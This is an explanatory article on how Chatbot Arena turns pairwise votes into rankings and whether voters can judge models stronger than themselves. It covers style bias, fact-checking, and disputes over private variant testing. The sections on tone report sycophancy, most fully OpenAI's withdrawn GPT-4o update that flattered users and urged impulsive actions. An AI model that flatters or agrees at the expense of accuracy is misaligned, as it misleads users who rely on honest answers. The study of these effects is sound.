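# Can human-preference leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena rank AI models that surpass their voters?

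## How votes become a ranking

Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical formula then turns millions of these choices into a score for each model. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena. They later renamed it LMArena and turned it into a company, which was renamed Arena in January 2026. Today's best models can do many tasks, in areas such as programming and mathematics, that most visitors could not do themselves. Researchers disagree about whether these visitors can still rank the better model first, and the answer depends partly on how the formula uses their votes.

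### From nine models to 427

Chatbots' open-ended answers are hard to grade with a program, but people can compare two of them, so the founders built the site on such comparisons. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) published the first ranking in *Chatbot Arena* on 3 May 2023, about a week after the site launched. It covered nine models and about 4,700 votes. Vicuna-13B, a chatbot from the founders' own group, led with 1,169 points.

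On 22 November 2026, Vicuna-13B ranked 393rd of the 427 models on Arena's Text leaderboard, which was based on 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, 7 more than Gemini 4 Argon, also from Google. Arena has separate leaderboards for web development, images, video and other work, and reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes across the whole platform.

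Each comparison on the site is called a battle. The user enters any prompt, and two anonymous models answer side by side. The user can keep chatting with both, and then votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the names after the vote and draws new models for the next battle. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the user sees the names count toward the ranking. Voters get no grading rubric because, according to *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), it would be hard to get so many different people to apply one consistently.

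Developers took an interest in Arena early, partly because its prompts keep changing, whereas the questions in fixed tests leak onto the internet and into models' training data. The site also let developers try a model on real users before release. Under the policy of LMSYS (2024), the academic group that then ran the site, a developer could enter an unreleased model under an anonymous label and learn its rating privately. By April 2025 the site had run more than 300 such evaluations, according to LMArena's *The first Chatbot Arena Leaderboard (May 2023)* (2025). Arena now earns its money by selling evaluations, and its customers include the laboratories whose models it ranks.

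### The formula

The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each competitor gets one number for its strength, and the difference between two numbers gives the chance that one beats the other. On Arena's scale, with scores $R_A$ and $R_B$:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

The 400 and the base of 10 come from the Elo ratings used in chess. A model with a 5-point lead is expected to win 1/(1 + 10^(−5/400)), or about 50.7%, of decisive votes. With a 100-point lead, it is expected to win about 64%.

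Only the differences between scores affect the predictions. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would leave the predictions unchanged, so someone has to fix the scale by hand. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) report in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that Chatbot Arena's operators did this by setting the score of one model, Mixtral 8x7B, to 1,114 and scoring the others relative to it.

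Arena can't observe the models' strengths directly, so it infers them from the votes by maximum likelihood, choosing the scores that make the actual votes most probable. If A wins 64 of 100 decisive votes against B, the best-fitting gap between their scores is 100 points. With three models, there may be no set of scores that fits every pair exactly. Suppose A beats B in 64 votes out of 100, B beats C in 64 out of 100, and A beats C in 70 out of 100. Two gaps of 100 points would make A a 76% favorite over C, which is more than the 70% observed. The best fit is two gaps of about 83 points, which predict 62%, 62% and 72%. None of these predictions matches the votes exactly, but each model's predicted total of wins equals its actual total.

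Until December 2023 the site used the chess rating procedure, which adjusts ratings after every game and gives recent games more weight. That suits players who improve or decline. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explained that most AI models stay the same from one vote to the next, so the team could calculate ratings from all the votes at once, regardless of their order. The ratings became noticeably steadier.

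The basic formula covers only wins and losses, so LMSYS chose to count a tie as half a win for each side, which pulls scores together. If a third of the votes between two models are ties, a 100-point gap corresponds to the stronger model winning about 71% of the decisive votes, rather than the 64% the formula alone gives. The conversion from points to percent is therefore approximate for real battles and tends to make contests look closer than they are.

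### Intervals and tied ranks

A different batch of voters would have produced slightly different scores, so Arena reports a 95% confidence interval around each score. This uncertainty matters more when the gap between two models' scores is small. The table uses ordinary sampling arithmetic to show how many decisive votes it would take for a 95% interval to rule out an even match between two models compared only with each other.

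| Lead in points | Predicted share of decisive votes | Votes needed to rule out an even match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1% | about 464,000 |
| 5 | 50.7% | about 18,500 |
| 7 | 51.0% | about 9,500 |
| 100 | 64.0% | about 45 |

Arena does somewhat better in practice because battles against other opponents also help measure the gap between two models. Still, small leads take many votes to establish. Arena (2026) shows a one-point gap between first and second place on the November 2026 board for software prompts.

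Since November 2025 the site has therefore given each model two ranks. The raw rank is its place when all models are sorted by score. The rank spread runs from the best to the worst place that the intervals allow. Arena defines a model's best possible rank as one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, and its worst as one plus the number of other models whose upper end lies above its lower end. Two models tie if their spreads overlap, which the raw rank alone does not show.

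### A scale without a top

Arena scores have no upper limit, whereas a test with an answer key stops at 100% and can no longer separate models once several get nearly everything right. A new Arena model that wins 64% of decisive votes against the current leader scores 100 points higher, and the next model can do the same. A model that won every battle would have no finite best-fitting score.

Having no ceiling on scores is a real advantage over fixed tests, but it is a property of the formula, which raises scores for any preference that voters hold consistently. If voters always favored the longer answer, scores could rise for as long as answers kept getting longer. (Arena adjusts for length and formatting with a procedure called style control.) Voters may also impose a ceiling of their own. If a model gives the better answer to every prompt, but voters notice this in only one battle out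 of ten and otherwise guess, it wins 55% of the votes, a lead of 35 points. That lead disappears if its rival's more pleasing manner wins over as many voters as notice the difference.

The first fifteen entries on the November 2026 Text board lie within 34 points of each other, so the formula gives the first about a 55% chance of beating the fifteenth. The scores would look the same whether these models are that similar at everyday chat or differ a good deal in ways voters mostly can't see.

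### What the fit takes for granted

Bradley–Terry gives each model a single strength, regardless of the subject or the voter. This is a simplification, and data from Chiang and colleagues show that a model's win rate can vary widely by topic. They sampled 30 prompts from each of several topics and had GPT-4 Turbo judge two older models, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python and 53.3% of those on movie recommendations. An overall score combines such results, so it depends on what people ask.

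The fit also needs a fair sample. Arena deliberately draws some pairs more often than others. LMArena explained that it showed new and top-rated models more frequently to get useful results sooner. The regression compensates by giving more weight to votes from rarely drawn pairs, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* states that scores stay unbiased whatever the sampling probabilities. Reweighting can correct for the choice of pairs, but not for who votes, and Chiang and colleagues expected mostly hobbyists and researchers. It also doesn't correct the bias that arises when a developer tests many private variants and publishes the score of the best one.

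Finally, the comparisons must link all the models. If one group of models were never compared with another, even indirectly, the votes could not determine the rating gap between the groups. Too few comparisons between groups can also make the gap unreliable. In 2023, the March version of GPT-4 was rated 1,201 and the June version 1,152, but the March version had been taken off the site before many newer models were added. LMSYS listed the missing matchups among the possible explanations for the difference and brought the March version back to collect new votes.

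### Testing the one-strength assumption

If each model has a single strength score, A's gap over B and B's gap over C determine how often A should beat C. This follows from Luce's choice axiom, a principle from 1950s mathematical psychology that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction on 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. They suspected that the better of two versions of the same model would win more often than its score suggests, because the versions share most of their habits and voters compare them on the few details where they differ.

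When two related models competed directly, the stronger one tended to win more often than their other results implied. Llama 3 70B took 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. Those percentages correspond to rating gaps of about 105 and 73 points. Across the data, the effective gap between two versions of one model was 1.37 times its nominal size. The factor was 1.26 for different sizes within one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same laboratory. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave weaker evidence of the same pattern.

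The damage to the ranking is slight because about 89% of the votes compare unrelated models. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for relatedness, models moved by 2.2 points on average and by 8 at most, and no two models from the same family swapped places. But 8 points is more than the current gap between first and second place, so the result supports the overall order more strongly than it supports the choice of first place. The result also shows only that the scores summarize the votes well, which they could do perfectly even if the voters shared the same mistaken taste.

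### How few votes can change first place

Huang and colleagues asked how many votes one would have to delete to put a different model on top. They could not test every combination of votes, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential ones and refitted the scores to confirm the change. In a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, deleting two (0.003%) was enough to swap the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In each deleted vote, a GPT-4 version had lost to a model ranked 43rd or lower. Such upsets have an unusually large effect on the scores because the formula gives them a very low probability.

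The number is less alarming than it sounds, because Huang and colleagues searched for the most damaging votes, and chance would hardly ever remove exactly those. Sports rankings can be fragile in the same way. In a set of 109,892 professional basketball games, deleting 17 changed the leader. The check reveals a first place that was never secure, which Arena's rank spread is already meant to show. But the rank spread can miss some cases. In some datasets, a model that led alone even after allowing for the intervals lost that position after a few deletions.

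The most robust AI ranking in the study was MT-bench, where experts compared answers to 80 carefully designed questions. Changing its leader required removing 92 of its 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that the expert judges and better questions explain the difference. MT-bench also had only six models, so the gaps between their scores were probably larger.

### When a model surpasses its voters

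A model surpasses its voters when it does a task better than they could. That alone does not necessarily make their votes unreliable. There are three situations to distinguish.

Sometimes the voter could have written the answer. Someone who asks for a polite email to a landlord knows what a good one looks like, and the model mainly saves time.

Voters can sometimes check an answer they could not have written. A person who can't program may ask for a web page with a working calculator, then press the buttons and see whether the sums are right. The model has surpassed this voter at programming, but the vote is still informative as long as the voter actually tests the calculator.

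Voters sometimes can't tell which answer is right. A patient who asks which of two drugs is safer with a rare kidney disease may get two confident, well-organized answers that disagree. The patient can then judge them only by qualities such as tone, length or apparent thoroughness. If these qualities correlate even slightly with accuracy, a very large number of votes can still produce the right ranking. Otherwise, more votes only narrow the confidence intervals around a wrong ranking. The scoring formula doesn't account for whether a voter could tell which answer was better, so the patient's guess moves the scores as much as a specialist's judgment on the same pair.

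## What voters reward besides correctness

### Length

Length is the easiest to measure of the surface qualities that can sway a voter. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often voters chose the longer answer on a separate voting site that they ran in October 2026. Ten AI agents had each trained a chat model from the same starting model, and visitors compared the models' answers in blind battles like Arena's. The longer answer won 72% of the 999 decisive votes in which the answers differed in length. Its share rose from 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer to 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Each length group held only 88 to 220 votes, which is too few to rule out a nearly even split at 57% but enough to rule one out at 81%.

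Some of this preference is reasonable. The lowest-rated model was trained by an agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and 21% of its answers were under 150 characters. Someone who wants an explanation has good reason to prefer a fuller answer. The agents then received the votes on their own models and three more days to train. The median answer from the DeepSeek agent's model grew from 61 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 508. The model had trailed NVIDIA's own chat version of the starting model by 207 points, and this gap shrank to 35, even after an adjustment for style. Another model gained 98 points with answers of about the same length as before, so ratings could also rise without longer answers. But across the ten models, gains in human ratings had no visible relation to gains on standard tests.

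Extra length also seems to help less once an answer is already long. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed about 137,000 decisive votes from Compar:IA, a French government voting site. A length advantage of one standard deviation was associated with 45% higher odds of winning among shorter answers and 6% higher odds among longer ones.

The preference for longer replies can nearly vanish under other conditions. In *SocialArena* (2026), annotators used detailed criteria to compare short role-playing replies and had to justify each choice. The longer reply won 51% of the time. The task, the criteria and the required reasons differed from Arena's set-up, so we can't tell from this result which difference mattered.

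### Formatting

Zilinskas and colleagues counted five kinds of formatting in answers on Compar:IA, and bold text had the strongest link with winning. Having one standard deviation more bold text than the opponent was associated with 19% higher odds of winning, enough to raise a 50% chance to 54%. Headings, lists and emojis had smaller effects, and code blocks had no detectable effect.

A 54% win rate corresponds to a rating advantage of about 30 points, nearly the whole gap between first and fifteenth place on Arena's November 2026 Text board. A model would get the full advantage only if it kept its lead in bold text in every battle, and some of the advantage comes from other features that tend to accompany bold text. When Zilinskas and colleagues also accounted for length and language, the 19% fell to 11%.

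Bold text mattered much less in longer conversations. In a fit with formatting alone, it raised the odds of winning by 30% when people voted after one exchange and by 7% when they voted after several. People who keep working with an answer may look past its layout, or the users who chose to continue may have differed from the others from the start.

Votes still reflect ability to some extent. For the ten models on RSI Arena, the rank correlation between progress on 12 standard tests and human ratings was 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order. Median answer length predicted the ratings about as well, with a correlation of 0.78. Scores in competition mathematics did not predict the voters' order at all. The model with the best score on AIME 2026, a contest for strong high-school students, ranked eighth with voters. Its hidden reasoning was very long and sometimes reached the length limit,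 which left people with a short or forced answer.

### Tone and flattery

LMArena's 2025 *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* used an AI model to classify the tone of answers and reported how often each tone beat the others. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, the win rate expected from a 100-point rating lead. Neutral answers lost more often than they won against every tone except mildly negative. Even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, which LMArena attributed to users who had asked the chatbot to insult them. These win rates aren't adjusted for model quality, so part of the advantage of positive answers may come from better models that also wrote more cheerfully.

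Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with users or praises them at the expense of an honest answer. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues labeled features of the answers in a public set of human comparisons. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that they found people tended to prefer answers that matched their own beliefs.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but users in small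 trials liked it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision. Such trials draw partly on side-by-side preferences, which Arena also collects.

Later experiments found a moderate preference for flattery. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than others. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it had understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it had given the most useful advice.

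In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of one OpenAI model that differed only in their instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy before agreement ended up correct on 81.9% of questions, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one. But when 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the versions, average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 for the accurate version and 4.41 for the uninstructed one. Adding flattery to the uninstructed version did not detectably raise satisfaction, perhaps because that version already flattered people a good deal. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and satisfaction on different tasks, and people may have disliked the accurate version's manner more than its disagreement.

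Flattery probably explains less of Arena's ranking than OpenAI's experience might suggest, because the evidence for it in Arena's own votes is weaker. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets, one of them from LMSYS. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* found that preferred answers in Chatbot Arena votes and two other datasets were only somewhat more validating on average, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate.

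### How style control works

Arena's main defense against these preferences is style control. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced it when GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which many users thought was clearly better. Style control has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025.

In the basic Bradley–Terry fit, only a difference in strength can explain why one model beats another. Style control adds four other possible explanations: differences in the answers' length and in their numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For each feature, the calculation takes the difference between the two answers and divides it by their sum. An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 therefore counts as barely longer (0.02), while 40 tokens against 20 counts as much longer (0.33), although the gap is 20 tokens both times. The calculation then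 rescales each feature so that one unit is one standard deviation. The chance of a win becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4\right)$$

where each β is a model's strength, each z is A's lead in one style feature, and each γ is the weight of that feature in the votes. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the sum into a probability.

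The regression estimates the strengths and the weights together. It can separate them because the same model writes more than its rival in some battles and less in others. If models win more often in the battles where they write more, the regression attributes the difference to length. The published score uses only the strengths.

Suppose model A's answers are always one standard deviation longer than model B's, with the same formatting, and A wins 60% of their decisive votes. Without style control, A leads by 70 points. LMSYS estimated a weight of 0.249 for length, so if two models were equally strong, the one with answers this much longer should win 56% of the decisive votes. Style control attributes that much of A's advantage to length, which reduces its lead to 27 points.

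In 2024 the adjustment moved GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2nd to a tie for 1st. The overall leader, a version of GPT-4o, kept its place.

Huang, Wang and colleagues used the same method on RSI Arena. The table shows the weights they estimated in their two rounds of voting, next to those from Chatbot Arena.

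| Style feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headings | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

The columns differ on which feature matters most. RSI Arena had few votes, and its first-round estimate for length is compatible with no effect. Long answers also tend to contain more lists and bold text, which makes it hard for the regression to separate the effects of these features. When LMSYS left length out of its calculation, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. The individual weights are therefore uncertain, even where the combined effect of style is clear.

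A style-controlled score estimates how two models would compare if they wrote in the same style, which in most battles they don't. In RSI Arena's second round, NVIDIA's chat model and the best agent-trained model were level on style-controlled scores. But in a final set of direct battles between them, some of which used web search, voters chose NVIDIA's model 39 times and the agent-trained model 18 times.

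### What style control leaves in

Arena's adjustment can correct only for the four features it measures, which include neither vocabulary nor tone. On Compar:IA, answers had 17% higher odds of winning for each standard deviation increase in vocabulary variety, a larger effect than bold text had in the same calculation.

In 2025, LMArena tested a broader version of style control that also adjusted for emojis and five grades of tone. Grok-3 fell, as did an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for chat, while Claude 3.7 rose. LMArena promised to bring the broader control to all categories soon, but Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), which begins in July 2025, had no entry adding it by late October 2026. Arena made other changes in that time. In August 2025, for instance, it stopped applying style control by default to its web search leaderboard, because style affected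 those votes differently. In May 2026, it began to adjust for an advantage of the left-hand answer in one type of battle.

### What style control may wrongly take out

Clear formatting can be part of a good answer. A numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow, and LMSYS pointed out that step-by-step reasoning can make answers longer and more often correct. If better models also format better, the adjustment penalizes them for something useful.

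Zilinskas and colleagues checked this against tests that involve no voters. If formatting merely misled people, removing its effect should bring the ranking closer to the results of those tests. For 38 models in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of ability, the rank correlation was 0.717 before style control and 0.703 after it. The adjusted ranking agreed slightly less well on all seven measures they used, though none of the differences was statistically clear. The index also lacked some of the models that style control moves furthest on Compar:IA's public leaderboard. The result undercuts the assumption that an adjusted ranking must be a better guide to ability, but it doesn't show that style control is harmful. Researchers would have to show voters the same content in different formats to settle the question.

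### Surge AI's charge

Surge AI thinks the votes are too poor for any correction to fix. The company wrote that Arena's visitors skim for two seconds and pick whatever looks impressive. It said it had examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one of its two examples, the winning answer said a line from *The Wizard of Oz* comes when Dorothy first sees the Emerald City, while the losing answer correctly said it comes when she arrives in Oz. In the other, voters preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117.

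Both examples show real errors, but the 52% is hard to interpret. Surge AI doesn't explain how it chose the votes, who judged them, whether the judges knew the outcome or how it treated ties. If the sample contained many pairs of nearly equal answers, careful judges would also have disagreed with one another. Surge AI also has a commercial interest, since it sells human ratings and competes with Arena for customers. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* describes public benchmarks as a way for Surge AI to sell its research, data or evaluation products.

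Votes on RSI Arena give some idea of how attentive volunteers are. Its organizers discarded 23% of the first round's votes as unreliable, including those cast too quickly for anyone to have read both answers. But when they included battles where one answer was off-topic, voters passed 100 of 102 checks. So most of these voters read well enough to notice an irrelevant answer, though that is much easier than noticing a misplaced film quotation.

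Arena regards its unpaid voters as an advantage. People bring questions from their own lives, and LMArena argued that without payment nobody has a reason to vote when unsure. It added that its users include specialists whom labeling firms couldn't hire. Someone who asks about their own code may know better than a paid rater what answer is useful. Goedecke, in *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, doubts that most votes come from people with such questions. He argues that people who ask a question only to compare two answers can be swayed by length and charm, while people who need to fix a program soon learn which model helps them do it. Surge AI's complaint that Arena has no quality control is out of date, because since September 2025 Arena has removed votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

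### Checking the facts directly

On 14 July 2026 Arena began to measure factual accuracy, which voters often miss. *Factuality in the Arena* describes an optional leaderboard that combines votes with automated fact-checking. The system takes a random sample of battles, splits each answer into claims, and keeps those that can be settled by a web search. AI search agents then estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average wins the factual comparison, and a larger margin counts as a stronger win. If only one answer makes checkable claims, it ties when they are true overall and loses when they are false.

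Arena then fits one set of scores to the votes and the factual comparisons, giving the factual comparisons a weight of 25%. If A won 60% of its votes against B but only 40% of the factual comparisons, its combined result would be 55%, and its lead would fall from 70 points to 35.

The first version covered about 130,000 Text battles, and 87% of the claims in them were true. As the weight on facts grew, most of the models that voters liked best lost points. OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models rose or held steady, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or held steady, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 dropped sharply.

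Arena found only a weak positive correlation between a model's popularity with voters and its factual accuracy. Nearly every developer's models had become more popular over time, but only OpenAI's had also become steadily more accurate. Google's most accurate models were still from the older Gemini 2.5 series. So a rising Arena score has been a poor sign of rising accuracy on checkable facts, and style control was never designed to detect this mismatch.

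The fact-checking averages over claims, so a wrong drug dose counts no more than a wrong publication date, and it can't detect bad advice built from true statements. An answer with no checkable claims never loses the factual comparison, even if it is unhelpful, which is one reason Arena kept most of the weight on votes. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) calls the checking "very pedantic" and presents its 25% weight as a compromise between accuracy and what people find useful. Visitors can't change that weight, and they see the adjusted ranking only if they switch it on.

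## Private testing, selective reporting and tuning for votes

Developers have strong reasons to want a high Arena score, and they know that voters tend to like long, cheerful and neatly formatted answers. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that people now evaluate billions of dollars of investment by these scores. A developer can test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result, or train a version to appeal to Arena's voters. In spring 2025, both practices led to a public dispute between Arena and a group of researchers.

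### The charge of favoritism

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed data on 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and others worked at universities such as Princeton and Stanford. They disclosed the connection to Cohere. The study grew out of talks in November 2024, when Cohere asked Arena's organizers why its model Aya Expanse appeared in few battles and learned that some developers were testing several unreleased versions at once.

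Arena's public data leave out battles with such private variants, so Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the models who had trained them. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on the image leaderboard. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard and Amazon had 7, while academic laboratories had none. These counts rely on the models' own answers, so some may be wrong. Another 14 models did not identify their makers.

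Arena denied favoring anyone. It said that any developer could test as many variants as Arena had capacity for, that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that large laboratories submit more models because they build more. It also said that Cohere had tested nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI, though Cohere had entered several of these as experiments for the study. Arena promised that a future policy would explicitly allow every developer to test multiple variants. This suggests that the 2024 policy had not made this clear, so a small laboratory might not have known that it had the same right as Meta.

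### Why the best of many scores is too high

If a developer submits ten equally strong copies of one model, their measured scores will scatter around the true score because each copy meets different prompts, opponents and voters. Publishing only the highest score tends to overstate the model's strength, because that score is the one that benefited most from luck. The Bradley–Terry fit can't correct for this, because it assumes that nobody chose the results after seeing them.

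The error depends on the number of copies and on the standard error, which measures how much a score typically varies by chance. Singh and colleagues calculate a standard error of about 347/√n points after n votes, or 6.34 points after 3,000. If the chance errors follow a bell curve, the highest of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value.

| Identical variants tested | Expected excess of the best score, in standard errors | In points, after 3,000 votes each |
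|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9.8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 12.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14.3 |

Arena estimates that luck alone adds about 11 points to the best score among 50 variants, while Singh and colleagues estimate 17.7. Singh and colleagues overstate the effect because they use the approximation √(2 ln N), which gives 2.8 standard errors for 50 variants instead of 2.25. Correcting for this leaves the two estimates only a few points apart. An error of 10 points hardly matters in the middle of the leaderboard, but it exceeds the 7-point gap between first and second place in November 2026.

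As Arena pointed out, this kind of error shrinks once the model is public, because new votes are no more likely to be lucky than unlucky. If Arena pools the old votes with the new ones, an excess of 9.8 points after 3,000 votes falls to 4.9 after a total of 6,000 and to about 1 after a total of 30,000.

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish the score of every variant permanently and to limit how many a developer can test at once, for example to three. Arena, which publishes results only for models that the public can use, made a milder promise to mark a score as "provisional" if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. The label would stay until the released model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. A developer who tested exactly 10 variants would not get the label. If a model already had 2,000 votes at its release, 2,000 more would remove only half of the excess in its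 score.

Variants of one model also resemble each other, which can reduce how much luck inflates the best variant's score. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examined this for leaderboards based on fixed tests, where related models get many of the same questions wrong. They found that 27 related variants need the same correction for luck as 5 to 19 unrelated ones, depending on how alike the variants are. The reduction is probably smaller on Arena, where different voters judge each variant on different prompts.

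Their audit also suggests that hidden selection is often a secondary problem. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by test results, they checked 394 cases in which one developer's model ranked directly above another's. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be statistically convincing even assuming no private testing.

Singh and colleagues tried the best-of-two strategy on Arena. In March 2025 they entered two copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling Arena that they were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena objected that the paper had left out the confidence intervals, which were ±27 points for the higher score and about ±20 for the lower. Arena was right that the scores agreed within their margins of error, since the 17-point gap is only about one standard error of the difference. But a developer could still have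 published the higher score and moved up four places.

### Selecting for voters' taste

In practice, developers rarely test identical variants. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of Aya Vision 32B, which had done about equally well in Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them. If their confidence intervals were as wide as those for the smaller model, the 38-point gap was slightly more than two standard errors, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version.

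The larger these differences are, the more a developer can gain from them. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain by drawing the variants' true scores from a bell curve. In one passage they report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and in an appendix a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. The first result requires a standard deviation of about 65 points between variants, and the second about 27. Arena objected, correctly, that the spread was an arbitrary choice. The abstract of the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* and Singh and colleagues' slides for it repeat the main findings but include neither figure.

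The appendix of the version revised in May 2025 comes closest to answering Arena, because it separates luck from real differences. In its example, a developer tests 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, and the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. Singh and colleagues, using the same shortcut, put the gain at about 56 points, but the exact expected gain is about 47. Fresh votes would remove only about 4 of those 47 points, because the other 43 come from choosing a variant that voters really do like better.

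Arena considers this remaining gain legitimate. It argued that private tests help developers find their best model, as a good benchmark should. This argument holds as long as voters prefer the variant that is better at the task. But suppose 50 variants are equally accurate and differ mainly in how warm they sound. The developer will then pick the one with the most appealing tone, and new voters will also prefer it because they share the earlier voters' taste. Style control would not correct this, because it does not adjust for tone.

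### Learning from Arena's data

Private tests also give developers data. A company that runs its own models sees every prompt they receive in battles. A developer whose models run on another company's servers could ask Arena for 20% of the data from its models' battles. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. They estimate that 83 open-weight models together received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%. Anyone can download open-weight models, but often under a restrictive license.

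Arena replied that open models had 40.9% of the battles, and that the paper's figure of 8.8% left out models such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The disagreement is mostly about which models count as "open", since the paper's two categories of open models add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Part of the imbalance came from how often Arena showed each model. On their busiest days, single models from OpenAI and Google appeared in about 34% of the battles that Singh and colleagues collected, compared with a peak of 3.3% for the small company Reka. Arena said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

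The data are useful partly because some prompts recur. Of the December 2024 prompts that Arena sent to Cohere, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January 2025. A developer with many recent prompts therefore already has some of next month's.

To estimate how much training on such data helps, Singh and colleagues gave three versions of a small Cohere model the same amount of training, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples coming from Arena. GPT-4o compared their answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena.

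| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly. On Arena's scale, moving from 23.5% to 49.9% against the same opponent would be a gain of about 200 points. Arena objected that the experiment isn't evidence about its own leaderboard, because an AI model, GPT-4o, judged the answers and the prompts were fixed. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's. But a correlation across ordinary models doesn't guarantee that people would favor a specially trained one as much as GPT-4o did, so the 200 points shouldn't be taken as a forecast.

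The experiment does show that a model can get much better at Arena-like prompts without improving on a general test. It is less clear whether this is overfitting, because Arena's prompts come from real people, and a model that learns to answer them well may have become more useful to those people.

### Models that stopped appearing

Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had almost stopped showing most of its older models. Of the 243 public models, 205 appeared in an average of ten or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired in its code. The share of models affected was somewhat higher for open models, at about 88% of open-weight and 89% of open-source models, compared with 80% of proprietary ones.

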